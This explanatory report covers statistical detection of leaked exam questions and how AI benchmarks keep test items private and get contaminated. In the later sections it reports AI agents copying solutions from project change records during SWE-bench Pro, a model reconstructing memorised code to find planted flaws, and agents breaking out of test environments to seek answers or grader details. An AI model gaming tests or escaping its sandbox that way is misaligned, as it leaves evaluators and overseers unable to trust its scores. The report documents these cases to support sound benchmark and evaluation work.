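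*Compromised Item Detection* instead fits a curve to each question's daily share of wrong answers and tests whether the curve slopes downwards. The researchers simulated an exam in which 500 people a day each answered 40 questions from a pool of 400. Twenty test-takers each leaked 10 questions, at random times in the first 25 days of the month, and the leaks then spread at different speeds.

| Time until half of new candidates know the item | Leaks found within the month | Sound items wrongly flagged | Average delay | New candidates who know the item by then |
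|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 68% | 2% | 12.4 days | 46% |
| 2.3 days | 97% | 5% | 3.9 days | 69% |
| Half a day | 99.7% | 4% | 2.6 days | 98% |

By the time the software flagged a leaked item, about half of the candidates or more already knew it, however fast it had spread. Slow leaks took longest to find, but fewer candidates benefited from them before detection. The detection rate for slow leaks was low partly because some began near the end of the month and had little time to affect the statistics.

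On the same simulated exam, Zhang's procedure with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent wrongly flagged between 74 and 90 per cent of the items that had not leaked. With a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, it wrongly flagged only 2 or 3 per cent, but it found 37 per cent of the slowest leaks, while the curve found 68 per cent. The comparison probably favours the curve, the newer method, because its developers designed the simulation and used leaks that grew gradually.

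The difference was just as large on the live adaptive exam mentioned earlier. The curve-fitting method flagged 32 of 2,905 items, while Zhang's procedure, with its nominal rate at 5 per cent, flagged more than 600, most of them probably false alarms. If the curve-fitting method had a true false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it would have flagged about 145 sound items by chance, so it is evidently stricter than that on ten days of data. But nobody has confirmed that any of the 32 items had leaked.

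Eight of the flagged items became much easier and then returned to normal. The researchers suspect that some candidates wait for a new pool, collect leaked questions from it and take the exam as soon as they have enough, before the pool changes again. They recommend taking a flagged item out of use at least temporarily, because nobody can know when it is flagged whether its success rate will return to normal.

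The curve also gives an estimate of when the leak began, which in the simulation was usually within about a day of the true date. A testing body can use this date to rescore people who saw the item afterwards, leaving out the suspect answers. In the simulation, rescoring made the ability estimates more accurate, but in the worst cases it left only about 22 of the 40 questions, which makes the margin of error about a third wider than for the full test.

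### Response times and whole pools

People who already know a question usually answer it faster. *Sequential Detection of Compromised Items Using Response Times in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Choe, Zhang and Chang, 2017) therefore monitors each question's average response time as well as its success rate. In simulations with a real exam's question pool, using both measures detected more leaks with fewer false alarms than using the answers alone.

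In *A Statistical Test for the Detection of Item Compromise*, Van der Linden and Belov identify the people who answered an item suspiciously fast and count how many got it right. Fast guessers mostly get a hard item wrong, so a large number of fast correct answers points to a leak. On difficult, highly discriminating items, the test detected a leak almost every time, even when no more than 10 people had seen the item beforehand. *Detecting Compromised Items With Response Times Using a Bayesian Change-Point Approach*, published in 2025, uses answers and response times together to look for the point at which an item's behaviour changed.

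A testing body also has to decide how many errors to accept across a whole pool of items. *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (2020), a framework from ETS, accounts for both the risk of flagging sound items and the risk of leaving leaked ones in use. It also corrects for changes in candidates' ability, which matters most for fixed forms, where a stronger group makes every item look easier.

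### Finding candidates whose answers match

Some methods look for candidates with preknowledge by comparing their answers with other people's. James Wollack's omega index, published in 1997, was designed to detect copying. It uses a statistical model to estimate how likely a person of a given ability is to choose each option, right or wrong. Adding up these probabilities gives the number of answers that two people working independently would be expected to share:

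ω = (observed matches − expected matches) / standard deviation

Suppose two candidates answer 60 questions, and the model predicts that their answers will match on half of them on average. They should share about 30 answers, with a standard deviation of about 3.9. If they share 45, omega, the number of standard deviations above the expected count, is also about 3.9. A value at least that high would occur by chance about once in 18,000 comparisons.

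This is strong evidence if the two people sat next to each other and a supervisor reported them. It is much weaker if the testing body found them by comparing every pair of candidates, because 1,000 candidates make about 500,000 pairs, and roughly 27 honest pairs would reach the same value by chance.

Omega can also detect people who studied the same leaked list, especially if they repeat the same mistakes from it. But two very strong candidates give mostly the same answers anyway because they get nearly everything right. On adaptive tests, two people may see only two or three of the same questions, too few for a useful comparison.

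*Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* uses matching patterns to find leaked questions rather than the people who saw them. If some candidates know the same group of leaked questions, candidates will get those questions right or wrong together more often than ability alone can explain. When 10 per cent of candidates knew 11 of 80 questions in advance, the method identified all 11 and wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of the other questions. It had trouble when fewer than 5 per cent of candidates knew questions in advance.

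### Fast answers and fresh questions

Response times can also help identify people who saw a question in advance. Researchers usually compare the natural logarithm of a person's time on an item with the average for that item, after allowing for how fast the person generally works. If an item typically takes 90 seconds and the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, a 20-second answer is three standard deviations faster than usual. A correct answer at that speed is suspicious, while a wrong one is more likely to be a guess.

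In *Using Response Time to Detect Item Preknowledge in Computer-Based Licensure Examinations*, Qian et al. (2016) looked for fast correct answers in two licensing exams. They estimated normal response times from people who took each exam early, then looked for signs that later test-takers had seen the questions beforehand. This only works if the early group hadn't seen them too. The article also describes a 2003 simulation in which a standard response-time check detected 30 per cent of unusual answer patterns and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of normal ones. A Bayesian version detected about twice as many unusual patterns but also produced more false alarms.

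Johnson and colleagues take a simpler approach in *When is fast too fast?*, setting thresholds for a candidate's time and score on the whole exam. Very fast perfect scores, like those on the IT exam, are easy to explain to a licensing board, but the thresholds catch only people who knew most of the questions in advance.

Another approach compares a person's results on old and new questions, as O'Leary and Smith did with the IT exam. *Detecting Suspect Examinees* (2017) calls the new ones "security items" and tests how well the method works as their number and difficulty vary. Suppose a candidate gets 27 of 30 suspect old questions right but only 10 of 20 equally difficult new ones. The gap of 40 percentage points is about 3.2 standard errors, which an honest candidate would reach less than once in 1,000 exams. If there are only 10 new questions and the candidate gets 5 right, the same gap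 would occur by chance about once in 320. More new questions give better evidence, but they take up candidates' time and cost money to write.

Comparing a person's scores requires knowing which items have leaked. Belov (2015), in *Comparing the Performance of Eight Item Preknowledge Detection Statistics*, explains that detection is hard because the testing body usually knows neither which items have leaked nor who has seen them. His preferred statistic, the posterior shift, measures how much the estimate of a person's ability changes when it is based on the suspect items instead of the rest. *Which Statistic Should Be Used to Detect Item Preknowledge* describes Sinharay's alternative, which is based on a likelihood ratio. The statistic's usual range for honest candidates is known, so a testing body can calculate the false-alarm rate in advance.

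Several methods try to identify leaked items and the people who saw them in a single analysis. *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection* (2019) uses answers and response times to look for unusual people and items, without a list of items known to be safe. Methods that need such a list can tolerate some mistakes in it. One still worked in simulations when 15 per cent of the supposedly safe items had leaked, but not when 30 per cent had.

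### Trials with known cheaters

Researchers usually can't check these methods on a real exam, because they don't know who cheated. In an experiment at the University of Virginia, researchers controlled who saw the questions. They randomly assigned 93 undergraduates to three groups before a 25-question GRE mathematics test. Two groups had 20 minutes to study 12 of the questions, one with the answers and one without. The third group saw nothing in advance.

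| Group | Score on the 12 disclosed questions | Average time on each | Score on the 13 other questions | Average time on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preknowledge | 7.7 | 77 seconds | 6.9 | 98 seconds |
| Questions only | 8.6 | 33 seconds | 7.1 | 104 seconds |
| Questions and answers | 11.3 | 20 seconds | 7.4 | 124 seconds |

The students who had seen only the questions scored about one point higher than the first group but answered more than twice as fast. A testing body that looked only at scores would have missed most of these students.

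The researchers then compared each response time with those of students without preknowledge who got the same result on that question. A standard grouping program sorted the 70 students with complete data. It identified 44 of the 46 who had studied questions in advance and wrongly flagged none of the other 24. With only 24 students in that second group, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 12 per cent.

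A real leak would be harder to detect. About two-thirds of the students had studied exact copies of the questions minutes earlier, and none of them had a reason to hide it. The method relied on a comparison group that had not seen the questions. When the researchers compared students with the whole sample instead, the number of unusually fast answers they detected fell from 521 to 57. A testing body that starts checking after a leak has spread may face the same problem, because many of the people it uses to define normal speed have also seen the questions.

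Seeing questions beforehand did not help in every experiment. Tiemann and colleagues (2014) asked 20 people to write down what they remembered after a test, then gave their notes to new participants. The notes made no significant difference to scores. People who knew in advance that they would have to recall the questions remembered only seven items and two answers accurately. Organised informers on a licensing exam have more reason to remember, so they may recall more.

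Data from real cheaters are rare. Cizek and Wollack (2017), in *Handbook of Quantitative Methods for Detecting Cheating on Tests*, used records from a licensing exam that included people who had illegally obtained live content beforehand. Researchers now often test new methods on the same records. But the exam programme decided who counted as a cheat, so if a new method catches someone the programme missed, the result looks like a false alarm.

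In *A Deterministic Gated Lognormal Response Time Model to Identify Examinees*, Kasli, Zopluoglu and Toton (2023) tested a response-time model on two real datasets and found that its performance depended heavily on first identifying the compromised items correctly. *Speed Difference Detection Based on Response Time Data* (2026) compared two new statistics with an established test of whether people answer suspect items faster. One of the new statistics, a Bayes factor, was the most sensitive of the three, and the other identified honest candidates about as well as the established test.

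*Few and Different* (2025) uses isolation forests, a machine-learning technique that repeatedly splits data at random. Unusual cases tend to end up on their own after only a few splits, so the software can pick them out without examples of known cheats. It doesn't show why a candidate is unusual, so someone who was ill or ran out of time may also stand out.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate method can accuse mostly honest people if few candidates cheat. Suppose 10,000 people take an exam and 1 per cent of them, or 100, have preknowledge. A method that detects half of the cheats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest candidates produces these results:

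- It correctly flags 50 of the 100 cheats.
- It wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 honest candidates.
- Of the 149 people flagged, 99 are innocent, or about two in three.

The table applies the same calculation to methods with published error rates, again assuming that 1 per cent of candidates have preknowledge.

| Method | Cheats detected | Honest people flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
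| Standard response-time check, 2003 simulation | 30% | 5% | 94% |
| McLeod's method for adaptive tests, with 15 of 28 questions leaked | 80% | 3% | 79% |

| Model used on anatomy exams, best rates | 91% | 2% | 69% |
| Model used on anatomy exams, worst rates | 60% | 32% | 98% |

McLeod's error rates come from the review of earlier methods in *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* After each answer, her method updates the probability that the person had preknowledge.

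*Item pre-knowledge true prevalence in clinical anatomy* estimated that between 1.2 and 3.7 per cent of students had preknowledge in medical school exams from 2009 to 2011, so the assumption of 1 per cent is realistic for some exams. It also found that weaker students who cheated were easier to detect because they gained more marks.

A testing body can reduce the share of its accusations that are wrong by requiring stronger evidence. If it lowers the false-alarm rate in the first example from 1 to 0.1 per cent and still detects a quarter of the cheats, it flags 25 cheats and about 10 honest people. It can also require two independent signs, such as an unusual speed and an unexplained score gap. If each sign detects half the cheats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest candidates, requiring both would flag 25 cheats and about one honest person. The two signs are rarely independent, though,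 since an honest candidate who works fast on familiar topics may show both.

Information from outside the exam helps more. Suppose investigators obtain the customer list of a coaching course, and 300 of its 1,000 customers saw live questions. The original method would flag 150 of those 300 and 7 of the 700 others, so fewer than 5 per cent of the accusations would be wrong. A test too weak to screen everyone can therefore support a case against people already suspected for another reason.

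Statistical evidence can also be much stronger for groups than for individuals. ETS's comparison of GRE scores in 40 countries showed where questions had leaked, but not which candidates had read them. The unusual scores in the Nepal case likewise implicated a group without proving that any particular person had cheated.

### Web patrols, tip-offs and marked items

Most of the leaks described so far, including those from ABIM, the radiology board and the SAT, were discovered through people or websites rather than statistical analysis. The main exceptions are the GRE score comparison, the USMLE investigation and the physical therapy federation's analysis of its exam.

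Web monitoring can find a leaked question before enough candidates have used the leak to make the question noticeably easier. In 2015 the physical therapy federation identified and penalised more than 250 people who had allegedly accessed or shared exam content on social media. But searches can't reach every private chat group, and finding a question online doesn't show how many candidates read it. Typing the full text of a live question into a search engine also gives a copy to the company that runs it.

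A tip and a statistical analysis can confirm each other. PSI, a company that delivers exams and sells security services, describes a client that received a document in the post that appeared to contain its exam questions. Matching software confirmed that they came from the client's question bank. PSI's analysis had already flagged several candidates for unusual results, and those results were on the same questions that appeared in the document. The client withdrew the questions and turned them into a practice test, which recovered some of their value.

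Mistakes in a leaked answer list can be especially strong evidence that a candidate used it. People who reconstruct an exam from memory often get some answers wrong, and anyone who memorises their list repeats the errors. If investigators obtain the list, they can mark a candidate's exam against both the official answers and the leaked ones. A candidate who scores much higher against the leaked answers probably used the list.

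A testing body can also plant errors by letting a list with a few wrong answers reach a seller. The best errors are answers that honest candidates rarely choose. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a paper on detecting students who copy from AI assistants, gives the calculation. If copiers choose a planted answer with probability p and honest candidates choose it with probability q, each match multiplies the odds that the candidate copied by p/q. Each answer that doesn't match lowers those odds, multiplying them by (1 − p)/(1 − q).

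Suppose 60 per cent of people who used a leaked list choose a wrong answer planted in it, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else. One match multiplies the odds that a candidate used the list by 12, and three matches multiply them by 1,728. If 1 per cent of candidates used the list, the probability that someone with three matches out of three did so is about 95 per cent. This assumes that honest candidates make the three errors independently. If one common misconception leads to all of them, the evidence is much weaker.

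Planting false answers may harm candidates who download the list believing that it is ordinary practice material. They would lose marks and come under suspicion without having meant to cheat. A less risky technique is to alter the question instead of the answer. A testing body could give each test centre a slightly different version, for example by changing a name or an irrelevant number. If a copy appeared online, that detail would show which centre it came from, as long as the person who posted it had copied the text exactly and not rewritten it from memory.

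## AI benchmarks that keep questions private: ARC-AGI, FrontierMath, SEAL and SWE-bench Pro

AI benchmarks have too few test takers for most statistical methods of detecting leaks, so their owners rely more on controlling who receives the questions.

### ARC-AGI: running the programs where the tasks are

The AI researcher François Chollet published the ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so nobody should be able to prepare for a particular task.

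The first version of ARC-AGI had 1,000 tasks, of which 800 were public, 100 were private and 100 were "semi-private" (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2024*, 2024). Competitors never receive the private tasks. They submit a program, which the organisers run on a computer with no internet connection so that the program can't send anything out. In 2024, each program had one graphics processor and 12 hours for all 100 tasks.

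The organisers can't test most commercial models this way, because those models run only on their owners' servers. Evaluators have to send each task to those servers through an API, and the owner could keep a copy. The organisers therefore added the semi-private set in mid-2024 to test these models. They have never published it, but they treat it as partly exposed and keep the private set for programs that run offline.

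ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmark, requires every company whose models it tests to agree to zero data retention, meaning that the company won't store the tasks it receives. Like the confidentiality statement for GRE candidates, this protection depends on the test taker keeping a promise.

Precautions that keep questions private can also affect the score. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) reports that a system built on commercial models solved 76.1 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks but 72.9 per cent of the semi-private ones. Land attributes the gap partly to OpenAI's no-storage mode, which stopped the model from using tools, and to faults in OpenAI's service during the run. Chance could also explain the gap, because a score on 120 tasks has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

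### Five years with the same 100 tasks

The private tasks in the first version of ARC-AGI stayed the same through four competitions between 2020 and 2024. The organisers estimate that they reported about 10,000 scores on these tasks. The number may be higher, since the 2024 competition alone drew 17,789 entries, although some may not have produced a score. The organisers didn't claim that anyone had stolen a task, but they worried that each score gave competitors a little information about the hidden tasks, so that programs gradually became tuned to them.

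*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) lists other faults in the original ARC-AGI. The best program in 2020 solved only 20 per cent of the private tasks, but that year's entries together solved 49 per cent, mostly by trying huge numbers of possible rules. Nearly half the tasks therefore rewarded computing power as much as reasoning.

The public tasks also seemed easier than the private ones, which made it harder to spot programs that did well only on familiar material. The organisers considered a score overfit, or tuned to the public tasks, if the public and semi-private results differed by more than 10 percentage points. A leading 2024 entry scored 62.8 per cent on the public tasks and 47.5 per cent on the semi-private ones. That counted as overfit, but part of the gap may have come from the difference in difficulty.

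ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has 1,000 training tasks and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each: public, semi-private and private. More than 400 members of the public tried out candidate tasks, and the organisers divided the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between the three evaluation sets. Under the 2025 competition rules (ARC Prize, 2025), the live standings showed results on the semi-private set, while results on the private set determined the winners. Competitors had to share their solutions before seeing their final scores.

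*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams that year. The semi-private tasks may therefore have produced more scores in one season than the organisers estimated for the old private tasks in four competitions. The private tasks leaked far less information, although the programs worked on them too. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), by entrants to the next competition, says that a single 12-hour offline run covers both sets and that only the semi-private score was available during the competition.

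### Hidden tasks that don't resemble the public ones

The foundation came to think that secrecy hadn't been enough to protect the first two versions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a developer can have a model invent tasks like the public ones, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, the model would have practised on tasks close to most of the hidden ones, even if none had leaked. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, partly because Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's colour numbering without being told it. This suggests that the model knew the public material, not that it had seen a hidden task.

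The third version, launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. It has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. The public games are easier, and most of the private games work on different principles. The foundation tests commercial models on the semi-private set. It uses the fully private set for its competition and shares it with very few partners. The official leaderboard leaves out scores from the public games, and to show why, the foundation released a program that scores 100 per cent on those games by replaying human moves.

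The foundation used to treat a wide gap between public and semi-private scores as a sign of overfitting. In the third version, a gap is no longer a sign of overfitting, because the sets are so different that a gap is there by design.

Ten members of the public tried each game, even the fully private ones, to confirm that people could solve it. Each tester saw only about nine of the 414 candidate games, and on average two or three of those nine would have ended up in a hidden set. A leak from one tester would therefore do little damage.

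A newer benchmark, *Continual-ARC* (2026), uses the same offline method for a set of 50 hidden rules. Its makers compared the candidate rules with all 1,920 public ARC tasks and dropped six that matched. They have frozen the set to keep later results comparable with earlier ones. They run each entrant's program themselves, so they could instead write new rules and rerun the old programs on them.

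### SEAL: one turn for each developer

Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, accepted that testing models through an API exposes the questions, so it limited how often each developer could benefit from that exposure. Its SEAL leaderboards, named after its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab, opened in May 2024 with tests of coding, instruction following, mathematics and Spanish. *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests* reports that each test had roughly 1,000 private examples and that Scale first tested 11 models from five companies.

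Under a rule in a footnote to Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), a model is normally eligible only the first time its developer has any model tested on the prompts. After that, Scale assumes that the developer may have the prompts in its logs. A later version of Scale's leaderboard page repeated the rule, although by then the company was combining private datasets with open-source ones.

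The rule makes each set of prompts single-use for each developer, much like the GRE that ETS planned and then abandoned. A company that submits a small model uses up its one chance on that set, even if it releases a much better model a month later. If each company wanted to rank three models a year, Scale would need three new sets of prompts a year for each leaderboard, or 12,000 prompts a year for four leaderboards of 1,000 prompts each.

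Scale said in 2024 that it aimed to refresh its SEAL leaderboards several times a year. Outside accounts differ on whether it has. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists the updates as continuous, while *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) calls them irregular.

Scale also allows exceptions for major launches when it thinks the risk of overfitting is low. It greys out these entries and notes the risk. This is more honest than mixing them in with the others, but the exceptions probably cover the models readers most want to compare.

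Scale supplies training data to companies whose models it ranks, as Truong and colleagues point out, and the rule doesn't address this. A client's training examples could resemble the test prompts even if nobody copied one, because the same company, and possibly the same annotators, produced both. Outsiders can't check for this without seeing the prompts.

Truong and colleagues recommend that benchmark owners keep the questions secret but publish everything about how they designed and validated the test. They cite the SAT as a precedent and say leaks among human test takers are relatively contained because people remember little. This understates the SAT's leaks, since cram schools widely circulated its old forms.

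### FrontierMath: who can see the problems

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours, and sometimes days, to solve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs it. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the first 300 problems (Tiers 1 to 3) were completed on 28 February 2025. Fifty harder problems (Tier 4) followed on 30 June 2025.

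OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A company whose models take the test can therefore read some of the questions in advance, which no licensing board would allow a candidate to do. If OpenAI's models did much better on the problems the company can read than on equally hard ones it can't, that would suggest access had helped.

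The check is weak when the groups are small. If a model can solve half of all problems and each group contains 20, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so only a gap of 30 points or more would be convincing.

Other developers don't have this access, but they receive problems when Epoch tests their models through an API. Epoch has published only 12 problems, two of them from Tier 4, and normally reports scores on the rest.

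On 12 June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected | Problems left | Of which private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 | 285 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 | 41 |

A faulty problem can go unnoticed for a long time because software does the marking. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and Epoch's system marks it right or wrong. If the stored answer is wrong, the system rejects every correct solution, and the problem looks too hard for current models. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post by a consultancy, reports that scores rose for all models after the correction, while the rankings changed little. The original scores were therefore more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how much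 mathematics each could do.

### SWE-bench Pro: public tasks and broken tests

Scale also built SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can modify existing software. Each task gives the model a real project's code as it was before a past change, along with a description of the change, and the model's solution has to pass a set of tests. The public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Clauday's blog post *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* gives a total of 1,865 tasks, which would leave 1,134 outside the public set.

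Keeping a task private protects it only if its solution is also hard to find. Anyone can read the original programmers' solution to an open-source task in the project's history, so a benchmark owner can hide which changes it chose but not the answers. SWE-bench Pro draws tasks from both open-source projects and companies' private code, which doesn't have this weakness.

The public tasks had an even simpler flaw in that models could look up solutions during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. As with the Auto SAT program, a model could cheat this way without having seen the tasks beforehand.

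OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation that July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated each of these, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the public tasks are broken. The reviewers didn't examine the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

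Some tests required details missing from the description, and some descriptions were vague or misleading. Other tests were so loose that incomplete work passed.

The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, so a model that passed 587 tasks (80.3 per cent) must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers named loose tests as the main problem in only about 69 tasks, so the other 36 or more passes came from tasks with some other fault, such as an unstated requirement. The model may have used the surrounding code to infer what was missing, or it may have memorized the original solution.

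### Whether secrecy delayed the corrections

Epoch corrected Tiers 1 to 3 more than 15 months after completing them, and Tier 4 after nearly a year. During that time few people outside Epoch could look for mistakes. Value The Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*, a report on a financial news site, gives an earlier estimated error rate of 7 to 10 per cent. If Epoch was relying on that figure, outsiders had little means of checking it. Among 12 typical problems, about one would be faulty at an error rate of 8 per cent, and about five at 42 per cent. Even a small public sample can expose such a large error in the estimate, provided the owner picks the sample at random and not from its best problems.

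But public benchmarks have kept their errors for just as long. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, an earlier set of 500 coding tasks, in August 2024 and abandoned it only in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) lists contamination and faulty tests among its reasons. The errors in SWE-bench Pro were also publicly visible. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes an account by someone who audited the set, judged 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable, reported the problem to the project and got no reply.

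A better explanation for the timing is that the checking tools improved. OpenAI writes that faults are easier to find than they were even a short time ago, because models can now inspect the descriptions, tests and failed attempts. Reviewers also know to check a question when several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the stored one. Weaker models would have given many different wrong answers, which would not have helped reviewers find the fault.

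Secrecy probably delayed the FrontierMath corrections somewhat, mainly because nobody could challenge the low estimate. Publishing the problems wouldn't necessarily have led to quick corrections, since few people can check a problem that takes a specialist days to solve. Unlike an exam candidate under New York's disclosure law, an AI model also can't challenge a faulty question.

Benchmark owners can find errors without giving up secrecy. For the second version of its benchmark, ARC Prize required at least two members of the public to solve every evaluation task independently, which would expose most wrong answers before any model was tested on the task. Doing the same for FrontierMath would mean paying a second specialist for hours or days per problem, but the expense would be modest compared with the damage from discovering that 147 of its 350 problems had errors. Exam bodies accept a similar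 expense when they try out new questions on real candidates.

### Leaked, faulty or mastered

A benchmark can stop being useful because models have seen its questions, because the questions are faulty, or because models can now answer nearly all of them. The remedy depends on which of these has happened.

| Test set | Hidden items | Who has received them | Time in use | Why its owner or users moved on |
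|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, private | 100 | Programs running offline | 2020 to 2024 | Repeated scoring, tasks open to brute force, uneven difficulty |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private and private | 240 | Model companies under no-storage agreements (semi-private only), offline programs | From March 2025; last competition in 2026 | High scores, suspected training on similar tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3, semi-private and fully private | 110 | Model companies (semi-private only), offline programs, a few partners | From March 2026 | Still in use |
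| SEAL, 2024 sets | About 1,000 each | Each developer, normally once | From May 2024 | New prompts planned several times a year |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 41 after correction | OpenAI (part of FrontierMath), companies whose models Epoch tests | June 2025 to September 2026 | Mastered |
| SWE-bench Verified | None | Everyone | August 2024 to February 2026 | Leaked, and partly faulty |
| SWE-bench Pro, public | None | Everyone | Recommended by OpenAI from February to July 2026 | Partly faulty |

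In September 2026 the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that Epoch had declared FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent, which matches 40 of the 41 private problems, and had then solved the last one that no AI had solved. OpenAI could read part of the benchmark, so preknowledge might explain the result. This is less likely because Anthropic, which didn't have that access, had already reached 88 per cent on the corrected Tier 4 in June with Fable 5, according to Digital Applied. Anthropic could have kept problems from earlier API tests, so the comparison doesn't rule out a leak, but the simplest explanation is that the models had become good enough to solve the problems.

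If a test has leaked, replacing its questions with new ones of the same difficulty should bring scores back down. This would make no difference if models have mastered the test, and the owner would have to write harder questions. Earlier scores on a mastered test remain valid, but scores on a leaked test are in doubt from the date of the leak, which the owner may not know.

Human exams rarely wear out in this second way, because each year's new candidates have to learn the material for themselves. AI developers can build one model's abilities into the next, so Tier 4 would not have lasted long even if nobody outside Epoch had ever seen a problem. If Astra worked out its answers independently, its agreement with the stored answers on at least 40 of 41 problems also gives Epoch good evidence that the June correction fixed them.

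## How AI models come to know test content

To tell whether a model's high score comes from ability or from leaked questions, a benchmark's owner needs to know how test content can reach a model and what traces it leaves. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) sort five routes by the precaution that would block each one, and conclude that keeping a test set private blocks only one of them.

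### Routes into the model

In pre-training, the first of two main training stages, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it copied from the web. Benchmark questions posted online can end up in this collection unintentionally. Keeping the questions private prevents that, but it helps much less if they are based on public material. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genetics benchmark built from published case reports. A model trained on those reports can recall the answer to a question that was not in its training data.

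The security company Irregular ran into this problem when it tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Irregular inserted new security flaws into open-source programs and asked the model to find them. The model knew much of the original code, so it could look for differences from the version it remembered. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that GLM-5.3 rebuilt from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some of those runs, the remembered code only supported a finding the model had already reached.

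Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Developers often have the model attempt a task many times and reward the attempts that pass its tests. If a benchmark's own tasks get into this stage, the model can learn from the rewards what the hidden tests accept, without reading them. Even without a leak, training on similar tasks can raise scores, as ARC Prize suspected of its grid puzzles.

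The developer of a commercial model may also get test content from an earlier evaluation, if it kept the tasks sent to the model. Its logs usually contain the questions and the model's attempts, but not the stored answers or hidden tests. To train on these tasks, the company would have to work out the answers, for example by paying specialists or by keeping answers that match across repeated attempts. For a set as small as FrontierMath's 41 private Tier 4 problems, that would cost little compared with training a model. None of the studies described below measures how often logged tasks end up in training, and only the companies could check.

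An agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, can also find answers during the test. It can find them on the web or, as happened with SWE-bench Pro, in a project's records of past changes. Angulo and colleagues, and Chivers of the news site Semafor, report that in 2026 agents from several developers broke out of their test environments, and that some were looking for answers or details of the grader.

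A benchmark owner can't rule this out in advance, because it depends on what one model did in one run. Angulo and colleagues therefore want evaluators to review each run's transcript and report what they find alongside the score. In their study, two coders checked 41 model reports and evaluation papers and found none that addressed all five routes, although the coders often disagreed about which questions applied to a document.

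### Base models that recite the test

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for traces in what a model writes. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested four public base models, which have been through pre-training only, on 20 public benchmarks. Their method has four steps:

1. They give the model a few solved examples, followed by one test question.
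2. They switch off the signals that normally end an answer, so the model keeps writing until it reaches a length limit.
3. They compare what it writes after its answer with the rest of the test set, ignoring any question that was in the prompt.
4. They count an item as leaked only if the model writes out the whole question, any options or passage that go with it, and the reference answer.

Every word must match, though capitalization and spacing may differ. A paraphrase doesn't count, and neither does a different program that solves the same problem. The prompt here contains no part of the item. Some earlier probes gave a model the first half of a question and asked for the rest, so a good guess could look like memory.

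ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, sometimes answered a test question and then wrote out the next items in the test set in order. In one run on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, 14 of the next 15 items matched the test set completely. In another, on the programming benchmark HumanEval, it reproduced a misspelling of "example" from the original file.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
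|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval items leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA items leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K items leaked (school arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main items leaked (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
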